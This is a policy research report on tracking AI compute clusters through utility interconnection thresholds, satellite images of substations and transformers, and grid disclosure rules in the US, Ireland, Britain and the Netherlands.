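If the power sources are identified correctly, gas plants will power about 45 percent of the computing. Grid connection records would cover the other 55 percent, probably under the names of three companies. The gas plants appear in separate records under a fourth name. Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* reports that Ohio filings list Will-Power, a subsidiary of Meta's partner Williams, as the builder and operator of the first two plants, which are 200 MW each.

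Meta supplied some of the best evidence that these are parts of one project. Its paper *Building Prometheus* (2026) explains how the company connects chips in several buildings into a single cluster. Epoch AI used regulatory filings, land-use maps and satellite images to work out which buildings belonged to the cluster. An infrared drone video from August 31 helped match buildings to the Socrates South power plant. Turbines with 69 percent of the plant's capacity were running, and four of the six tents beside it (67 percent) had warm roof vents.

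Location alone is weaker evidence. While looking for one of the Prometheus sites, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same area. Adding up every data center there would have combined the computing of three competitors.

Documents about the gas plants were also a better guide to the start date than the buildings were. The northern tents looked finished in August but had no power. According to several documents, the plants were due to be finished in the second half of 2026, so Epoch AI expected the first six northern tents to be running by the end of November, about 18 months after workers began clearing the land.

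### Microsoft's linked campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia

Microsoft's Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and near Atlanta are much farther apart, at roughly 700 miles, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. A dedicated fiber network lets them train one AI model together, and Microsoft plans to add more sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company chose distant sites because of the land and power available. The biggest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space at any single facility, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025).

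No single state regulator oversees both connections. Wisconsin's utilities belong to a regional grid operator, while Georgia is outside any such operator's territory. QTS built the Georgia campus, Microsoft rents it and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably uses some of them, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Epoch AI estimates the campus has 636 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 769,000 H100s. Two more buildings are under construction there, and Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will rent them.

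Workers started clearing the Georgia site in April 2023, two and a half years before its first buildings began running in October 2025. Microsoft announced the site and its link to Wisconsin in November 2025. An outsider could therefore have known well in advance that a large data center was coming, but would have had much less notice that it would work with another one.

Air permits would probably not have helped much in estimating the size of Microsoft's Atlanta data center. Microsoft considers the local grid reliable enough that it left out on-site generation for the AI chips there, so a permit may list few backup generators.

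### Utility thresholds, and how many sites would fall below them

Zahedi, Anilkumar and Zamani (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities*, compared eleven utilities and grid operators and found no consistent definition of a large load. The most common threshold was 50 MW. Some organizations also consider voltage. For example, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, uses 10 MW for loads connected at 69 kilovolts (kV) but 50 MW at higher voltages. Definitions are also changing quickly. AEP, the parent company of AEP Ohio, was treating projects case by case at the time of Zahedi and colleagues' 2025 survey but had a fixed threshold a year later.

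The table adds Memphis, which was not in the survey. For each threshold, it shows how many H100s that much power could run and how many equal sites a cluster would have to be split across for each site to stay below the threshold.

| Threshold | Where it applies | H100s at the threshold | Sites for 150 MW | Sites for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | Memphis (system impact study) | 2,500–2,900 | 31 | 201 |
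| 10 MW | SPP, at 69 kV | 4,900–5,700 | 16 | 101 |
| 20 MW | Long Island | 9,800–11,500 | 8 | 51 |
| 50 MW | Most common in the survey | 25,000–29,000 | 4 | 21 |
| 75 MW | Texas | 37,000–43,000 | 3 | 14 |

The minimum number of sites needed to keep each one below a threshold is the cluster's total power divided by the threshold, rounded down, plus one. A 150 MW cluster in Texas, where the threshold is 75 MW, would need three sites, because two sites of 75 MW would both reach the threshold. Sites below a threshold still leave records, because a customer needs the utility's agreement to connect even 5 MW, but the utility may ask for less information and do fewer studies.

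These divisions are hypothetical, and the documented cases are quite different. With Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.2 for cooling and losses, each set of six Prometheus tents needs about 185 MW and each Vantage building needs at least 77 MW, all above the highest threshold in the table. In Memphis, xAI asked for two separate increments of 150 MW at its first site, and the local utility reported both openly.

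I found no sign in the records from Ohio, Georgia or Tennessee that an AI developer split a load to stay below a threshold. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because few people look closely at small connections. Developers have limited reason to do it today, since crossing a threshold usually means extra studies, deposits or contract terms, which a company in a hurry may dislike but can normally accept. A legal limit on computing would give them a much stronger reason to split loads.

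Whether a cluster counts as a large load also depends on whether the rule applies to individual buildings or whole sites. According to *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026), Meta has disclosed a 150 MW cluster with 83,000 chips in five 30 MW buildings. If a 50 MW rule applied to individual buildings, none of the five would be a large load. If it applied to whole sites and the buildings shared one, the cluster would be three times the threshold.

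### What division costs

Each additional site needs its own land, grid connection, cooling, security and staff. These costs are substantial, but the chips cost more. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, land and utility works. If using many small sites instead of one large one raised the $12 billion by 50 percent, the total would rise by $6 billion, or 16 percent. That would deter most commercial developers, but perhaps not a government determined to build the cluster.

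Splitting a cluster across sites also slows training. In a typical training run, each chip processes part of the data and then shares its results with all the others, so that they can update the model together. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explains in Microsoft's account that one slow connection makes every chip wait. Light takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fiber, far longer than it takes to cross a building.

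The capacity of the connection can matter even more than the distance. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, produces a set of updates of about 16 terabits. A link that carries one terabit per second would need 16 seconds to send it. Meta is building links between regions that can carry 16,000 to 48,000 terabits per second, and the slowest of these could send the same updates in about a millisecond. Even so, the network inside one of Meta's buildings can typically carry about 4.5 times as much traffic as the building's connection to the layer that joins the buildings.

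A cluster divided into many small sites would need many such links, at least 13 for 14 sites and at least 100 for 101. Microsoft and Meta have instead connected a few very large sites, which suggests that dividing a cluster is expensive enough that companies avoid it when they can get the power in one place.

Some AI work is easier to divide between sites. Microsoft points out that training now includes several kinds of work with different requirements, such as reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data. Chips that generate data do not need to synchronize at every step, so distant sites can probably share this work with much less loss. A rule that covered only sites joined by very fast links could therefore miss computing that contributes to the same model.

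### What remains visible

Splitting a cluster across several sites does not reduce the number of chips or the total demand for electricity, so a forecast for a whole utility or region would still include the load, although it might not identify the sites as one project. The fast links between sites can also leave evidence. Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for its AI network and increased its total mileage by more than 25 percent in a year. Some of that was repurposed cable, which would have been less noticeable than new construction.

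Satellite images can help connect sites that look alike. Epoch AI identified Amazon data centers in Mississippi partly by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. A shared design is good evidence of a shared owner, but it does not show that two sites are used for the same AI model.

In principle, a utility might find evidence in its meters that two sites are working on the same training job. Large training jobs make a data center's power use rise and fall, so if power use at both sites rose and fell together, the sites might be running the same job. Microsoft already smooths these swings to protect the grid, however, so the signal could be weak.

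Small sites are more likely to go unnoticed. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of capacity.

### Adding up loads by owner

To add up a developer's sites, a rule-maker would first have to decide whose sites to count. The company that applies for power is a poor choice. QTS owns part of Prometheus and built Fairwater Atlanta, so adding up its requests would combine parts of Meta's and Microsoft's clusters. Counting only requests in Meta's name would leave out the buildings Meta rents. Front companies make it harder to tell whose sites are whose when nobody has to disclose their owners.

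The owner or main user of the chips is a better basis. A rule could require whoever applies for power to name that company and report any later change. For Fairwater Atlanta, the applicant would probably have to name both Microsoft and OpenAI, so the rule would also need a method for counting shared capacity. Otherwise, the same chips could be counted twice or not at all.

Dividing a project among several requests makes each one look smaller than the project, but existing disclosure rules address a different problem. In June 2026, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) asked PJM to justify its lack of a rule requiring the disclosure of "substantially similar" pending requests for the same customer. FERC mainly wanted to deter speculative requests and duplicates, which make a project look larger than it is.

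One rule may not catch both duplicate requests and clusters split over several sites, as a Texas bill shows. The House version of Senate Bill 6, as published by the Texas Legislature, requires customers to disclose a similar request if its approval would lead them to change, delay or withdraw the current one. A developer that needs three sites for one cluster would not withdraw any of its three requests, so it might have nothing to disclose. The bill as introduced also covered requests outside Texas, while the House version was limited to the state. Either version might have missed a link like the one between Microsoft's two campuses.

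### Adding up loads by site or substation

Grid operators have their own reason to add up nearby loads, because many medium-sized data centers can threaten the grid as much as one huge one. In July 2024, a fault on one 230 kV line in the eastern United States caused about 1,500 MW of data-center load to drop off the grid, according to Zahedi and colleagues.

According to the earlier survey by Zahedi and colleagues, ERCOT requires extra monitoring and coordination when the facilities at one substation total more than 25 MW, even if each is below ERCOT's 75 MW threshold. Dominion and Southern Company can also treat a load below 50 MW as large because of its location or characteristics. This discretion is useful when several modest requests look related, but only if someone at the utility notices.

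Counting by substation is imperfect because one site can use several, as Colossus does in Memphis. FERC's suggested definition of a large load avoids this problem by counting a single site "behind one or more points of interconnection" as one load. The definition would not combine separate sites. It also leaves out data centers that share a connection with a power plant, and FERC is handling those in another case.

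### Adding up phased requests

Developers often start small and add capacity later. A utility that looks only at the initial request, or considers each addition separately, could miss the size of the whole project.

The House version of Texas Senate Bill 6 handles this fairly well. It applies to new or expanded connections when the total load at a site would exceed the threshold, so a 50 MW addition to a 50 MW data center counts as 100 MW. It also covers anyone who takes over the customer's interest. FERC's suggested definition refers to a "new" customer with a peak load of at least 50 MW, which might leave out an existing customer that expands.

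Eight of the eleven organizations that Zahedi and colleagues surveyed ask for a buildout schedule, which can reveal later phases in advance. The schedule covers only what the customer already plans and is willing to disclose. xAI's second request in Memphis would have been easy to add to the first, because both were for the same site and in the company's own name.

Any time limit for adding requests together would have to be long. In Epoch AI's timeline for Prometheus, the first building starts operating in September 2025 and the last tents in mid-2028, almost three years later. A rule that combined only requests from the same year would probably miss part of the project.

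Utility Dive reports that ERCOT's batch study also brings together requests from the same period, but only those of 75 MW or more. Someone would still need ownership information to tell which requests belong to the same cluster.

### Small loads on local distribution lines

Loads of 10 to 30 MW often connect to local distribution lines or to lines just above them in voltage. Thomas and Matevosyan found that local utilities and state regulators generally oversee these connections, without direct FERC involvement. The process can be faster than connecting to the high-voltage network, and utilities usually do not require a detailed computer model of the facility. Because there are several separate processes, regional grid operators may struggle to see how much load is accumulating.

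FERC's suggested definition would not close this gap, because it covers only connections above 69 kV. SPP's coverage is somewhat broader, because its 10 MW threshold applies to connections at exactly 69 kV.

Thomas and Matevosyan describe small "bridging" connections, in which a data center starts on local lines while the utility builds a permanent high-voltage connection. The data center may then grow to hundreds of megawatts. If the local utility reported the planned final load at the start, regional operators would in some cases get years of extra notice.

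Lowering the threshold for everyone would produce many irrelevant reports, because car factories, cement plants, small steel mills and semiconductor plants can all use 10 to 30 MW. A lower threshold for data centers alone would be more useful, but utilities would need to know what each customer plans to use the power for. In the survey by Zahedi and colleagues, only AEP and Southern Company asked what the facility would be used for. More utilities may soon ask, because NERC said in a May 2026 alert that it expects them to collect this information from large computing facilities.

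## Substations and power lines as visible signs of a new load

A large data center on the grid needs a nearby substation and high-voltage lines to feed it, and most of this equipment stands outdoors. Anyone with a sharp enough satellite image can look for it, even if the utility redacts the data center's load, the developer spreads the load over several applications, or the country publishes no grid records.

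Power lines carry electricity over long distances at high voltage because this loses less of it as heat. A substation's transformers then lower the voltage to the level a data center's equipment needs. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists guide by a trained image analyst, describes a typical American substation as a flat gray lot. The lot holds steel frames called gantries, box-shaped transformers, and busbars, the metal strips that carry current between pieces of equipment. An analyst needs a resolution of 50 centimeters or better to identify these, meaning that each pixel covers at most 50 centimeters of ground. Sharper images may also show incoming lines and their towers, and a new line through woodland leaves a long cleared strip.

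A switchyard looks similar to a substation, but it only routes power between lines at the same voltage and generally has no transformers, so it is much weaker evidence of how much power a site will receive.

### From transformers to megawatts

Nearly all of a data center's grid power passes through transformers, so their combined rating sets a rough upper limit on the supply. Manufacturers rate them in megavolt-amperes (MVA). Multiplying by the power factor, which is close to 1 for most data centers, gives megawatts:

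maximum supply ≈ (transformers installed − spares) × rating in MVA × power factor

Suppose an image shows three 100 MVA transformers, and the power factor is 0.95. If the data center can use all three, the limit is 285 MW, enough for about 140,000 to 163,000 H100s by the conversion used earlier. But utilities often install enough transformers to carry the full load when one fails. The limit is then 190 MW, or 93,000 to 109,000 H100s. The extra transformer may share the load in normal operation, so it looks the same as the others. A utility may also install a transformer early for a later phase of the project.

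Transformer nameplates aren't legible in satellite images, so unless the rating has been published, an analyst has to guess it from the transformer's size or from similar equipment elsewhere. The incoming line or the customer's contract may also limit the load to less than the transformers can carry.

Substations are harder to assess from images in China and the Gulf. Epoch AI notes that a rectangular building often covers a Chinese substation, with only the cables outside. The Federation of American Scientists reports that substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also be indoors, to control their temperature. Beside the Ajman data center there, the utility's equipment is in a plain white-roofed building. Analysts can't count the transformers in an indoor substation unless an earlier image shows them before the roof was built. The building's size is a poor guide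 to capacity, because some indoor substations use gas-insulated switchgear, which needs far less space for the same capacity. An image of such a site can be evidence that it has a grid connection, but gives little idea of how large the connection is.

### The third substation in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists tried the method on xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus, where an image from October 19, 2025 shows three substations. The local utility, MLGW, had published a Google Earth image in July 2024 marked with the capacities of two of them. The third is about the same size as the larger of those two, so the federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

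| Substation | Capacity | What MLGW reported in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 8 MW, published | Supplying 8 MW |
| Northwest | 150 MW, published | Supplying 142 MW |
| Southeast | About 150 MW, inferred from its size | Under construction for another 150 MW |

MLGW's figures confirm the inference, but this was an easy test. MLGW published its update five months before the satellite took the image, so the right answer was already available. Most sites will also lack a comparison as good as the neighboring substation, which has a known capacity and was built for the same customer a few months earlier.

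The study treats the gap between 142 and 150 MW as a sign that images can't give exact figures. More likely, xAI had approval for 150 MW in total and took 8 MW of it through the old substation. In that case, the image was a fair guide to the new substation's capacity, and the contract determined how much of that capacity xAI used.

Timing was a bigger problem, because the third substation was visible in October 2025 but the extra 150 MW had apparently still not arrived ten months later. Adding up the three substations' capacities would have given 308 MW of grid power, about twice what the site was getting. That total would still have been too low for the data center as a whole, because it leaves out the gas turbines.

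As in Memphis, a finished substation stood beside an idle building at the Vineland data center. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a survey by a company that monitors industrial sites, describes drone images from March 9, 2026 that show the substation and a first 50 MW building with all its rooftop cooling equipment. SynMax concluded from thermal images that the building was not operating, five months after its reported startup date.

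Heat may be the best way to tell a working substation from an idle one, because a transformer gives off more heat when it carries a load. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British company with thermal-imaging satellites, released an image of the cooling systems and substations at a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. The resolution is 3.5 meters, enough to distinguish large pieces of equipment. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says customers can detect the date a data center starts running. This is a sales claim, but if it is true, thermal imaging would fix much of what went wrong in Memphis. It might also help identify spare transformers, though a spare that shares the load will be warm too.

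### Six estimates for one building in Abilene

Analysts get better results when they check the substation against other evidence. The best-documented example is the data center in Abilene, Texas, the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion venture by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Epoch AI used six estimates to reach its figure of 147 MW for each of the site's eight buildings. Some came from direct reports of capacity, and others from models based on the cooling equipment or the chips. The substations and gas turbines visible in images gave further evidence.

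A calculation from the chips gives nearly the same answer. The developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). With the figures used earlier for the GB200 system, the sum is:

50,000 chips × 1.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.4 ≈ 146 MW

Eight buildings at 147 MW each need about 1,180 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Epoch AI projects for the site. The six estimates per building range from 139 to 190 MW, which would put the total between 1,112 and 1,520 MW. That difference of 408 MW could power 200,000 or more H100s, so although the six estimates agree fairly well, the uncertainty is as large as the power needs of a second large cluster.

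Abilene also shows why substations alone would not be enough to determine how much power a data center uses or which project they serve. The site uses both grid power and on-site gas, so its grid connection need not match its load. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand there, and Microsoft has since joined Crusoe to develop 900 MW next door. A new substation in the area could serve either project, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that a substation beside a data center may be unrelated to it.

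Some sites may not need a new substation. Stargate's planned data center in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw power through a substation that already serves a Foxconn factory, much as Colossus began with the old Electrolux substation. At least three of Stargate's seven American sites use on-site gas. Epoch AI still counts a substation, along with cooling equipment and backup generators, among the three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse, because it expects almost every site to connect to the grid eventually. A government that wanted to hide a cluster could avoid connecting it to the grid. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. They estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW before cooling, so a covert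 power plant as large as those reactors could run a large cluster.

Where a substation exists, analysts can use it to catch errors in other estimates. Epoch AI's cooling model once gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW for the size of Microsoft's Wisconsin data center building because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans. For those buildings, the substation and backup generators may be the only outdoor equipment analysts can use to estimate the load.

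### Knowing where to look

The Memphis and Abilene estimates were for sites that were already well known. Epoch AI seldom starts with an image when it looks for unknown data centers. It learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. The New York Times, for example, alerted it to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI then searched images of Madison County, saw a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings on it. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images are poorly suited to finding data centers without other leads.

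Epoch AI compared the computing capacity of the sites in its database with its figures for AI chip sales, and estimates that the database covers 46 percent of global AI computing capacity. Coverage has grown quickly. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that an earlier version covered 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

The 46 percent does not measure the share of data centers that satellites can find, partly because Epoch AI chose to leave out some of the missing capacity. It mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones. On the other hand, many of the sites in its database would probably not be there if someone had not written about them first.

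Automated searches might reduce this dependence on news. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program in 2025 that classifies buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They don't give the number of larger sites, so it's hard to know how reliable the perfect score is. They also don't report how many ordinary buildings the program wrongly flagged, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. The sample included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could be well below 10 MW.

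Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere in that range. Cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a small building is unusual. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW it fits inside a 12-meter container. By the conversion used earlier, 10 MW is enough for about 5,000 H100s, though Koopmanschap and Barten use a rougher figure of 10,000. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A search that works only above 10 MW would miss the great majority of data centers, but probably a much smaller share of AI computing.

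Substations are even harder for a program to recognize than data centers, at least in free images. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested seven AI vision models on 10-meter-resolution images and scored them by F1, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best score was 0.776 for data centers, but only 0.388 for transmission substations and 0.330 for the smaller distribution substations.

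Those scores exaggerate the difficulty in one way, because a model lost marks for confusing the two types of substation even though the labels were unreliable. When the researchers checked the labels in Maine and New Hampshire by hand, they could clearly assign only 42 percent of substations to one type. But the test was easier than a real search, since every image was centered on a known facility.

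Sharper images would help, but the Federation of American Scientists puts their price between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Photographing all of Texas once would cost about $10 million at the lowest price, and an early-warning system would need new images several times a year. It would be cheaper to watch for cleared land in free images and buy sharp ones only for promising sites. Grid records can narrow the search by giving a county or the name of a planned substation.

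### The objection that images do not show computing

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of AI computing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they doubted that anyone could easily determine the number or type of chips, or the power consumption, from an image.

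According to the study, ordinary satellite images do not show the chips inside a building, but they can confirm what a company has built and how far construction has progressed, and can support a broad estimate of capacity. The study adds that an image taken before the roof goes on may show the layout of the foundations, from which an analyst could estimate the number of rows of racks.

Heim and Pilz are right about the type of chip, which details about a substation cannot establish. Epoch AI usually infers it from estimates of which chips each company owned when the building opened. The inference matters because newer chips do much more computing with the same power. The reply to Heim and Pilz is stronger on power, since the Abilene estimates put capacity within a useful range, though the third substation in Memphis shows that capacity can differ from consumption. A capacity estimate may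 be enough for early warning, when the chips have not yet arrived and cannot be counted.

### When the equipment appears

Images can give warning only after visible work has begun. The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages, from site clearing to commissioning, and puts substations in the seventh, together with cooling equipment, when the building already has its roof and walls. A finished substation therefore usually means that a data center will start operating soon, within months if the utility delivers on time.

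Cleared land gives much more notice than the arrival of large transformers. The gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But cleared land could become a warehouse. Once large transformers arrive, a data center or another heavy user of electricity is much more likely, but most of the warning time has passed.

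The order of work varies. A utility that has to build a long high-voltage line may start clearing its route while the data center's site is still bare, and the route then points to where the power will be used. In Memphis the building was already standing, and xAI started running chips there before the new substation was ready.

Transformer orders come earlier than any visible sign. Dominion typically energizes a project three years after ordering the equipment, so an order can exist for two years or more before the substation takes shape. The manufacturer knows the buyer, the rating and the delivery date. The rating is better evidence of future capacity than an analyst's guess from an image. But these contracts are private, and the buyer is often the utility rather than the data center's owner. Utilities also order transformers for stock or as replacements, so an order may not be for a particular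 project. The auditors in Texas avoided this problem by asking each developer for its own orders of equipment with long delivery times.

Transmission plans are the earliest of these records that the public can normally see, at least in PJM's region. PJM's 2025 slides on Amethyst, the planned Virginia substation, gave about six years' notice of the load, far more than construction images normally would. The slides are weak evidence that the load will arrive on time, or at all, because the date could slip or the customer could withdraw. A later image of the site would show whether the utility had started building.

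## Ireland, Britain and the Netherlands: what European grid records disclose

PJM's planning slides usually give the county, megawatts and requested date of a new data center, even when they omit the customer's name. Grid operators in Ireland, Britain and the Netherlands mostly publish totals or maps of spare capacity instead. To compare the three countries, we can ask whether an outsider could find a planned 100 MW AI data center (enough for about 49,000 to 57,000 H100s by the earlier conversion) in the grid records, and how long before it started running.

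### Ireland: strict conditions and few public details

Data centers use more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity, and most of them are around Dublin, where the grid is short of capacity. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told network companies to offer a data center a connection only if doing so was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The CRU said a moratorium was not appropriate, but its criteria were strict enough to amount to one, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

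The CRU replaced those criteria in December 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists three main criteria for data centers above 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts here). The developer must provide new power plants at or near the site that can run on demand, and add enough renewable generation to cover at least 80 percent of the data center's annual consumption. The CRU also considers location. In January the Cabinet approved a plan to steer data centers toward regional "green energy parks" and away from areas of high urban growth, The Irish Times (2026) reported.

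EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, would learn about the 100 MW project early. Developers that need 20 MVA or more apply to EirGrid, and those that need less apply to the local network company, ESB Networks, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026). Applicants to EirGrid give the total import capacity and, separately, the data center's share of it on the *Data Centre Customer Application Form* (2026). The completed forms are not public, but an analyst who had them could tell a data center from a factory that shares its connection, which American records often do not allow.

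The figures released to the public are totals. EirGrid, ESB Networks and the gas network company surveyed possible demand on behalf of the CRU and found that new data centers might need 5.8 GW in the medium term, on top of the capacity already under contract. That is close to Ireland's peak demand, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). That much power could run roughly 2.9 to 3.3 million H100s, but the survey presumably includes many projects that nobody will build.

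EirGrid also publishes a *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) to guide applicants. Mondaq's *CRU proposed decision paper on large energy users* describes the CRU's draft policy, which would have required network companies to publish current and future grid capacity regularly. Capacity figures can reveal a little about customers. If spare capacity in one area fell by 100 MVA between two editions, the likely explanations would include a large new customer or a change in the operator's assumptions.

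Planning files are a better source, because Irish planning applications are public and the data center, its high-voltage substation and any power plant beside it all need planning permission. The new policy should make projects easier to spot, because it requires generation that matches the site's full import capacity. A developer that wants 100 MW from the grid must also provide about 100 MW of generation. A gas plant of that size will also need an environmental permit, which EU law requires for plants that burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more.

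These applications would probably give at least a year's warning, but no project has been completed yet to confirm this. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026), which implements the policy, dates from May and covers only applications received since December 12, 2025.

A planned law could also move some projects out of EirGrid's records. It would permit private wires, letting data centers set up their own networks and bypass the national one, according to The Irish Times' *New plan for large energy users envisages almost €19bn investment* (2026).

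### Britain: 73 GW of data centers in the queue

Contracted demand in Great Britain's connection queue tripled in seven months, from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Peak demand is about 45 GW. Nearly all the growth was on the high-voltage transmission network, where the total rose from 17 to 97 GW. The energy regulator published these figures in Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), along with the best public breakdown of the data centers in the queue:

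| Size of project | Projects | Total MW |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 MW | 58 | 1,446 |
| 50–100 MW | 51 | 3,492 |
| 100–500 MW | 166 | 36,632 |
| Over 500 MW | 40 | 31,408 |

The 100 MW project would thus be one of about 206 projects of 100 MW or more, which together make up 93 percent of the 73 GW. The table does not include names or locations.

Many of these projects are speculative. Ofgem estimates that building all of them would cost £693 billion, more than the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. As in Texas, holding a place in the queue has cost developers little.

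In November 2025 the system operator, NESO, asked customers in the queue about their progress. It identified around 140 data centers totaling about 50 GW, of which 71, totaling about 20 GW, had financial backing and a final investment decision, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power*. This remarkably high share may partly reflect who responded, since answering was voluntary and NESO notes that the responses came disproportionately from mature projects. Some respondents may also have used a loose definition of "decision", because 20 GW would cost £190 billion at Ofgem's average of £9.5 million per MW. NESO followed up in March 2026 with a mandatory request for information.

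At least 9 GW of the data center projects in the transmission queue entered it as battery projects and switched to data centers between May 2024 and August 2025. An early application date is therefore not always an early sign of a data center. Battery projects normally appear in the public register of generators, so an outsider might have known the site and developer for years without any reason to connect them with AI.

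### Why Britain has no demand register

In reply to an information request, NESO explained that it publishes its register of power plants and batteries twice a week and that anyone can filter it by customer, project and connection site. NESO has no equivalent register for electricity consumers.

In February 2026 someone asked NESO for the name, region, capacity and connection year of every demand site on the transmission network. NESO (2026) refused because the industry's connection code does not require a demand register and staff would have had to search contracts and other records by hand. It also pointed out that the Utilities Act 2000 makes it a crime, with some exceptions, to disclose information it obtains under the act. So outsiders cannot get an official list of even the large sites already running.

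NESO did give a total in its reply, about 20 GW of transmission-connected demand in the queue, which is hard to reconcile with Ofgem's 97 GW. The two figures have different dates, and NESO warned that its own could change substantially once it finished categorizing projects, so the difference is not evidence that 77 GW of demand withdrew. BeBeez, a business news site, reports that NESO estimates about 13 GW of demand can connect before 2030 and another 86 GW by 2035, which together come close to Ofgem's total.

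One public register is a partial exception to the lack of names. In 2025 NESO began replacing its "first come, first served" queue with one based on readiness, and existing projects had to apply for a confirmed place, known as Gate 2. NESO (2025) told another requester about the register, which lists these applicants. Readers can filter it for transmission-connected demand, and some of the projects have "Data Centre" in their names.

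An outsider could therefore have found some British data centers by name in 2025, years before they were due to connect. But NESO listed only projects whose developers consented, so a developer that wanted secrecy could stay off the register. Data centers with vague names, or on local distribution networks, would also be easy to miss.

Ofgem's *Connections End-to-end Review* (2025) proposed a "Demand Capacity Register" of accepted connection offers and their locations, covering transmission and distribution and updated at least monthly. The main obstacle is confidentiality under the Utilities Act. Some respondents suggested that customers should waive their right to confidentiality when they accept an offer. Others favored anonymous or aggregated data, though Ofgem heard that in remote areas even anonymous figures could identify a major customer.

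On September 25, 2026, Ofgem decided to introduce new connection datasets and opened another consultation on their design. It did not say in its announcement whether they would include the demand register.

### Britain's proposed fee and the wait for power

Ofgem has also proposed a refundable commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW for data centers above 40 MW. A developer seeking 100 MW would have to provide security of £24 million to £71 million when it accepted a connection offer. The security would be returned at energization and forfeited if the developer dropped the project. For the same load, Texas regulators' proposed deposit for an intermediate agreement would be $5 million. Because the British fee would also cover existing projects, the first payment deadline should show how many developers are serious.

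Developers would also have to show at set stages that they had ordered equipment with long delivery times and had a credible customer for the computing. Through the second requirement, network companies would learn who will use the chips, which grid records almost never show. Ofgem has not proposed to publish this evidence. It planned to decide on both measures by the end of 2026.

British projects can wait up to eight years for a connection, according to WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*. A public register of accepted offers could in principle give most of that time as warning, but the computing may start long before the connection is ready. Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026) reports about 117 active requests for gas connections, mainly from data centers that want to run before they get grid power, as xAI did in Memphis.

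HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on October 28, sets conditions for data centers seeking government support. Alexander (2026) reports in *'Completely lacking in teeth'* that those that qualify can get reserved grid connections and use on-site generation until the grid is ready. Reserved capacity could move a project ahead of others in the queue, so its original connection date would be a poor guide to when it starts.

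If a project is missing from NESO's register, the planning application is again the most likely early record. Local councils publish planning applications online, usually with drawings of the site. It is also harder to hide behind a front company in Britain than in Delaware, because the national company register, Companies House, is free to search and normally lists whoever controls a company. Ofgem checked its queue data against Companies House.

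### The Netherlands: a map of full grids

Dutch network companies are unusually open about their grid. Their association, Netbeheer Nederland, publishes a national map that shows where large customers can still get capacity, with separate layers for taking power from the grid and feeding power into it. Much of the country has no spare capacity for new large users. For congested areas, the companies also publish the size of the waiting list and studies of how they might free up capacity.

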